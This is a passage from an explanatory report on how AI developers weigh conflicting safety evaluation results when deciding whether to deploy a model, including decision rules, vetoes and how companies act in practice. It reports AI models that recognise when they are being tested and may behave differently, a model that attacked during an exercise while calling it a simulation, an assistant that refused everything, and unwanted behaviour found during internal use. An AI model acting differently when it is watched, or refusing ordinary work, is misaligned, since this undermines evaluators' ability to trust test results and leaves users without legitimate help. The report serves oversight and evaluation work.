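Agreement can mislead in the same way. The newer Claude models said that attacking was wrong and rarely attacked, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising a test.

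Newer models make this harder to judge. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) notes that the model's awareness of being tested shaped a choice it made in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5. As the post points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour or in which direction, so readers don't know how far to discount a good result.

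AISI's researchers do recommend a rule for one kind of conflict, in which a model misbehaves while stating that it is in a simulation. Evaluators should still treat the misbehaviour as important evidence. The statement is a weak reason to discount it because models also say this about real targets. Mythos 5 did so in the incident, and OpenAI has found models describing their situation as a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

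### Alarms that would have been false

Several conflicts from earlier sections would have misled a developer who stopped a deployment whenever metrics disagreed. Three leading models scored at opposite extremes on two prompt injection benchmarks, probably because someone had reversed the direction of a score. Claude Opus 4.6 looked much less safe inside a scaffold, mostly because the answer options were missing. Another assistant looked much more harmful after further training, but it may only have stopped refusing everything.

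All three conflicts were large, so size alone is a bad guide to whether a conflict is informative. A very large conflict between tests of the same construct is a good reason to look for a software error first. Reading transcripts or restoring the missing options takes little time compared with holding back a model for weeks.

### Rules for deciding

Once the developer has ruled out errors of this kind, the scores still have to produce a decision. Here is how five rules would treat A, B and C:

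| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Weighted average, with weights of 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05 | B wins with 87.0 |
| Best worst score | C wins with 70, against 60 for A and 40 for B |
| Floor of 65 on every metric | Only C passes |
| Veto if injection resistance is below 50 | A and C pass |
| Further testing | No decision yet |

The weighted average picks B although it resists only 40% of injection attacks, because a weight of 0.05 makes that weakness cost very little.

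Choosing the model whose lowest score is highest protects against a result like B's and requires no weights. But it compares percentages from different metrics, so it still needs a common scale. If the tester used harder tasks and every model's task success halved, the lowest scores would be 45 for A, 40 for B and 35 for C, and A would win. The rule also ignores every score except the lowest, so C's refusal score could fall from 90 to 70 and C would still win.

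A laboratory considering a single model can't use that rule as it stands, because it has no other model for comparison. It has to set a minimum acceptable score, which turns the rule into the same floor for every metric. The main advantage of floors is that they can also differ between metrics. A developer can require 95 on one metric and 50 on another, with a reason for each, without deciding how many completed tasks make up for one hijacking.

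However, a floor can make a small shortfall on one metric decisive. A model that scored 65 on all three metrics would pass, while A, with 90, 60 and 70, would fail by 5 points on one. Floors also give developers a strong incentive to raise a score from 64 to 65 and little incentive to raise it further.

When a model's score is near a floor, whether it passes is partly luck. C's task success is 70. If that is its true rate, it would still score below the floor of 65 on a test of 100 tasks about 12% of the time, and all three models would then fail. With 1,000 tasks, this would almost never happen. A cautious laboratory could require the bottom of the confidence interval to be above the floor. C would fail that requirement with 100 tasks, because its interval would reach down to about 61, but pass with 1,000. This gives the developer a reason to run larger tests, whereas a floor on the score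 alone sometimes gives it a reason to run small ones.

A model that fails a floor may still be fit to release, because a company releases it inside a larger system. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes deployed behaviour as a function of the model, its scaffold and the setting in which people use it. One hospital could pass on a model's first answer about a drug interaction, while another could require the same model to ask about allergies and current medicines before answering. Tests of the model alone would give both hospitals the same results.

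B's developer could therefore limit the tools available to B, but would then have to measure injection resistance again, because the same change can affect models differently. When Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models the same instructions to help users check their answers, one model rose to the top score and another didn't change.

### What vetoes cost

Giving every metric a veto is the safest policy if nothing is lost by withholding a sound model, but it can block many sound models. Suppose a laboratory runs ten independent safety tests, each of which wrongly fails a sound model 5% of the time. A sound model has a 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, chance of passing all ten, so the policy blocks about 40% of sound models. That share is lower if the tests share some of their errors, and falls to 5% if all ten make exactly the same mistakes.

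The laboratory could make each test harder to fail. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% per test would stop about 5% of sound models in total, but it would also miss more faults. Suppose a fault shifts the result of one test by two standard deviations and doesn't affect the others. That test would detect the fault 64% of the time with a false alarm rate of 5%, but only 28% of the time with a rate of 0.5%.

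Repeating a failed test on new items works better. If only a second failure on the same test stops deployment, each test wrongly stops a sound model 0.25% of the time, and ten tests together do so about 2.5% of the time. The repeated test catches the fault 41% of the time. Only models that have failed a test need the extra testing. Repeating a test reduces only the false alarms caused by chance. A scorer that wrongly counts detailed refusals as harmful will do so again on the second run.

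A different kind of test can deal with that problem. In the earlier calculation, the probability of a hidden fault was 14% after the metrics disagreed. Suppose the developer then commissions an independent investigation that detects 80% of faults and raises a false alarm about 10% of sound models. If the investigation finds a fault, the probability rises to 56%. If it finds nothing, the probability falls to about 3.4%, which is lower than before the metrics disagreed. It would find nothing about four times in five, so the developer would usually release the model with better evidence that it is sound.

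Further testing is often the best response when metrics disagree, but it can become a way to avoid deciding. A developer who keeps testing until a model passes will eventually release a faulty one. Before running more tests, the developer should write down which results would stop the release.

Some faults appear only once a model is in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing pre-release tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. The pause was possible because few people had the model. OpenAI made the first safeguards after the pause deliberately conservative and has since been adjusting them to reduce unnecessary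 interruptions.

### What companies do with conflicting results

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals or indirect measurements, even when metrics such as A/B tests look good. It also promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress.

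The rule fixes OpenAI's mistake by letting informal evidence stop a release, but it leaves to judgement how strong a tester's unease has to be. If any one of ten testers could stop a launch, and each independently objected to 5% of sound models, the company would again hold back 40% of them. Relying on judgement is probably reasonable for evidence that nobody can quantify well. OpenAI's later *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three sources of evidence (fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits) and explains where each falls short.

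In its recent releases, Anthropic has weighed mixed results instead of letting any one poor result block a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without its production safeguards, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but also refused malicious requests least often. In longer conversations, it handled the topic of biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled surveillance and influence operations worse. Anthropic released the model with a temporarily wider safety margin in the filters that guard against jailbreaks.

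An earlier *System Card* from Anthropic (2026), for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, shows how incidents can change an assessment without stopping a release. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because events in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It then released one model in two forms. Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while direct access to Mythos 5.1 is limited to approved users. A release like this falls between the yes and no that a floor produces, but Anthropic accepts that Fable's filters will block some harmless work.

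Anthropic does let weaknesses decide one assessment, where they make a model look less dangerous. Its CB-2 threshold covers models that could replace the rare expertise needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic considered some of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses disqualifying for that level, and Opus 5.5 hadn't improved on several of them. Refusing to let strengths make up for a weakness is cautious on a safety metric, but makes it harder to conclude that a model is dangerous when the metric measures dangerous abilities. This can be right, since a weapons project may fail at its hardest step. But a test that underestimates the model on one essential skill can then put it below the threshold.

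Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its overall judgement about misalignment with eight claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This form of argument lets the company explain why one result should outweigh another, which a formula can't do. But it is harder for outsiders to check than a formula, because the company decides how much each claim counts.

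Under the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should define risk levels in advance and leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments. Conflicting results are one source of that uncertainty. If a model scores just below the limit on one sound test of a danger and well below it on another, the company should plan around the result closer to the limit to preserve the margin.

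Outsiders will have trouble checking whether companies do this consistently. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, tried to compare the documents from a week of major releases in September 2026. They found that laboratories often test different things, or run the same benchmark in different versions or with different tools or settings. A regulator who wanted to hold every company to the same minimum would first need them to run the same test in the same way.
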